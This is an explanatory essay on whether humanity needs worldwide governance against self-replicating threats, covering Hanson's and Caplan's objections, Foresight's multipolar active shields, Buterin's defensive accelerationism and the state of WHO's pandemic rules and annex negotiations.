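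The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a worldwide tyranny might last longer than earlier ones because it would have no rivals. A totalitarian state has to find successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, it must expose potential successors to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would not face that choice, so Caplan concludes, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), that movement towards one is the great political danger. In Econlib (2008), he wrote that uniting against threats to humanity might be the greater threat, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

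Robin Hanson, also an economist, writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or computer attacks. He cites Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By Sandberg's measure, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal for their price, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

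This is a fair reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about replicators. A rifle or a bomb does damage roughly in proportion to what the attacker spends, whereas a replicator builds most of its own copies. We therefore could not see the danger in past figures on lethality per dollar until somebody had released one.

Hanson also warns that very unlikely disasters are a poor basis for policy, because people can imagine extreme scenarios that support either more government or less. He is right that this makes the two risks hard to compare. His argument is stronger against building worldwide surveillance now than against modest steps, such as monitoring DNA synthesis, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

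### Hanson's case that a world government risks suicide

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a world government could destroy everybody without an outside enemy. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood is suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A government faces the same problem, because even a small risk each year adds up. Hanson counts as suicide any misjudgement or refusal to listen to reason that ends in the government's destruction. If the mood of a universal government changed every second, it would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

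If one of many powers destroys itself, the others can take over its land and resources. Hanson considers this kind of competition a robust long-term solution. He suspects the temptation to centralise is the largest obstacle to humanity's long-term survival, and that it may explain why nobody has seen alien civilisations. In the later post *Beware Competent World Govt* on Overcoming Bias, he says he had missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that works well but has bad values.

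Hanson's solution, rivalry between powers, works only if the others survive when one makes a fatal mistake. Suppose each power has a 0.1% chance per year of making one. A single world government would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. With ten powers, if any one's mistake kills everybody, the chance of lasting a century falls to 37%. Hanson accepts that this can happen with nuclear weapons. A state that released a replicator during a hopeless war might also destroy its neighbours. Rivalry therefore protects humanity against self-destruction only if each power can withstand what the others might release.

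Several readers of Overcoming Bias replied that rivalry is the main danger. One argued that wars between states are the chief cause of mass suicide, so preventing it requires international disarmament. Another pointed out that when communities have killed themselves, it has usually been after losing a battle, which would be less likely under one government. Others thought elections and divided powers make sudden suicidal decisions much rarer than Hanson assumes. But a reader who disagreed noted that a world government would still have to arm the forces that carry out its orders.

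The Cold War gives the critics some support. Bostrom notes that the two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak, and that one study estimated their chance of avoiding nuclear war at below 50%. John F. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Some prominent scholars believe the risk was always very low, so these figures are far from settled. But a world government would have to be quite unstable to be more dangerous than a rivalry with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in a single crisis.

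### How multipolar active shields would work

In Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, who co-wrote *Unbounding the Future* with Drexler, tried to avoid both dangers. They accept that a few people may soon be able to kill everyone, as well as Hanson's argument about central power. They propose "multipolar active shields", in which many parties each run part of a worldwide defence and none controls the whole. It would work in four steps.

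Under encrypted monitoring, sensors everywhere would watch for dangerous uses of technology but encrypt what they recorded, so that nobody could simply look at it. The model is a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives in a bag but reveals nothing else about the contents. Some face-recognition software can already search encrypted images and report only whether a suspect is in them.

The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous, and the system would reveal information only when it found a match. An operator could show that its sensors followed the agreed rules by using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. An early American system called ThinThread would have worked somewhat like this, decrypting a person's data only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The National Security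 Agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without these protections.

In this proposal, each shield would monitor the other shields as well as everyone else. This is meant to keep the system safe even if any one operator is corrupt. All rules and designs would be public.

If a sensor network detected an attack, machines would stop it. If one of the shields used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down.

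The last step needs a fairly even balance of power. If one country owned more than half of all the machines, the rest could not stop it. The balance could also change quickly. If one of ten equally strong shields turned on the others, it would face nine times its own strength. But if its machines could double every 1,000 seconds and the others could not, it would match their combined strength in about 53 minutes. The parties would need firm limits on copying and would have to notice any violation within minutes.

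Dividing control among several shields does not rule out tyranny. If six of ten shields can overpower the other four, the parties that control the six could call the others rogue and remove them. This would still be harder than capturing one central authority, because six separate parties would have to agree.

### The problems its designers admit

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller acknowledge that while a nuclear test is easy to notice, dangerous biology or nanotechnology could take place on a tiny scale in an ordinary building. Monitoring might therefore have to reach inside people's homes. They say that everyone should be "aghast" at this amount of surveillance and should fight it, but they fear that something like it will come anyway.

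Abuse by a defence's operators is also harder to detect when it involves information rather than violence. Others can see a machine attack somebody, but they may never find out that an operator has copied private data. The encryption that protects people's privacy makes such leaks hard to spot. Sensor reports can also be mistaken or deliberately falsified, and an automatic system acts on them regardless.

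Their main worry is the transition to a world with such shields. If all parties deployed their shields together, everyone might be safer. But whoever is ready first could deploy alone and use the shield to disarm rivals as well as attackers.

Suppose country A will soon finish such a shield. Country B counts being conquered as a loss of 100 and a war now as a loss of 40, so it does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that A will use the shield to conquer it. A can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first, so a war can start even if neither country wants one.

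The Foresight Institute chapter offers no simple answer. It suggests sharing the designs openly, mutual defence pacts, more trade, and contacts between scientists like those that helped to prepare arms-control treaties during the Cold War. All of these would make B less afraid of A, but B still would not know what A's shield could really do. Drexler had hoped that one developer would have an overwhelming lead. War would then be less likely, because nobody could defeat the leader, but everyone else would depend on the leader's good intentions. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller admit to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

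### Whether the design is local

Multipolar shields would be a worldwide defence, with sensors everywhere, the ability to respond everywhere and a common set of rules. Only control would be divided, as it is in a body's immune system.

The design is therefore good evidence that a worldwide defence does not logically require a single authority, but it does not support the idea that separate local defences are enough. It also does not fully deal with refusals. A country that refused the sensors would leave a gap, and if the other parties forced it to accept them, they would be acting as a world authority towards it, even if they decided jointly.

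Common rules also make it more likely that all the parties' defences fail together, because an attacker could design a replicator that the shared public definition doesn't cover. Each party could add secret tests of its own, but the others might suspect that those tests served another purpose.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, especially ones that people can adopt without asking anyone and that do not need a powerful organisation to run them. His examples include air filters, better ventilation, early detection of disease, vaccines and more secure software.

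Buterin's plan overlaps with what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom supports that, but says it cannot solve the problem alone if attack keeps its advantage even when both sides have the best possible technology. Buterin is more optimistic, as his plan relies on defence being able to win in enough areas.

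A local defence could work well against a pandemic that grows in an undefended region. Suppose clean indoor air prevents 70% of infections. As in the New Zealand example, that reduces an R of 2.5 to 0.75, so a thousand infected arrivals would lead to about 4,000 cases in total, whatever happened in the rest of the world. Air filters, like vaccines, keep working however many travellers arrive.

Cheap defences would also leave less of the world undefended. Once somebody has developed a good air filter, any country can copy it, so the research is a best-shot good. But buying and maintaining the filters still costs money, so poor countries might go without them unless richer ones helped to pay.

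The plan is much weaker against a replicator that ruins something everybody shares, such as sunlight or the world's forests, because nobody can protect these by buying a filter. Against such threats, voluntary defences would have to cover nearly the whole planet, or somebody would have to prevent the first release.

Buterin has himself considered worldwide control when local defences seem insufficient. In January 2025 he discussed a way to pause AI development in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all the others. This system too would operate worldwide under divided control, since any one of the three bodies could stop the machines but none could secretly favour one country. He presented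 it as a fallback if milder measures, such as legal liability, were not enough.

### What the world's disease rules can compel

The rules that countries have agreed through WHO, mainly the International Health Regulations, are the closest thing to an existing worldwide defence. A government must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours and report it within another 24 if it might become an international emergency. WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, so outbreaks are harder to conceal than they were during SARS.

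These duties are legally binding, but WHO has no way to punish a country that ignores them. When it declares an emergency, it can only recommend what countries should do. Amendments agreed in 2024 took effect for most countries in September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules, but no penalties. The United States rejected them, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the new rules.

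WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It includes plans for a global supply network and for spreading research and production across more countries. It states that nothing in it gives WHO "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law (PAHO, 2025), so WHO could not use it to impose vaccination or lockdowns.

The agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot yet sign it. Under the World Health Assembly (2025) resolution that adopted it, signing can begin only after the assembly also adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop using this material.

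A promise of vaccines would give countries something in return for the trade they may lose by reporting an outbreak. Pakistan's delegate said at the November 2026 talks that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The annex would also give WHO a power over companies that it lacks over states. Manufacturers that took part would sign binding contracts. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production as they made it, at least half of it as a donation. If they made ten billion doses in a year, WHO would receive two billion, enough for two doses each for a billion people, or a third of the three billion people in the poorest countries. If the vaccine were fully effective, that coverage would stop a disease with an R0 of up to 1.5. It would save many lives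 but would not by itself stop something like COVID-19.

Countries still disagree about who should control the samples. Cullinan describes a "federated model" proposed by African countries, in which pathogens and data would stay with countries or regional centres. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting their terms and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. This would prevent one body from controlling all the samples and data, and it might make countries more willing to take part. But it could be slower if each centre took its own time to approve requests, and delays matter when cases double every few days.

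The annex was due in May 2026, but the members extended the deadline by a year. Their latest round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they still aim to finish by May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" and three more rounds planned between January and March. The agreement will then take effect only once 60 countries have ratified it.

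### Countries that leave

WHO cannot force a country to stay a member. The United States left in January 2026, and Argentina completed its withdrawal in March, as Channels TV's *Argentina Withdraws From World Health Organization* (2026) reports. Argentina's government said it would continue to cooperate on health through bilateral agreements and regional forums. Czubaj's *Ninguna otra medida* (2026) reports that WHO's assembly took note of the exit and decided on no further measures.

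In October, 153 countries voted for a UN declaration on pandemics, and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it (The Rio Times, *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, 2026). The vote shows broad support for cooperation, but the declaration is not binding, so it gives no one the power to enforce that cooperation.

A country outside WHO can still detect outbreaks and share what it finds, and the United States has good reason to protect its own people. But nobody can rely on its warnings or money as before. Many international flights pass through American airports, so a delay in reporting an outbreak in the United States could harm other countries more than a similar delay in a remote place.

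These events support Bostrom's warning that, by the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another that had accepted it might have changed its mind. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and the annex will have taken another two if countries meet the new deadline. Countries that want to act together against a fast replicator could not negotiate during an outbreak, so they would have to agree beforehand on who may open the stockpiles and on what evidence.
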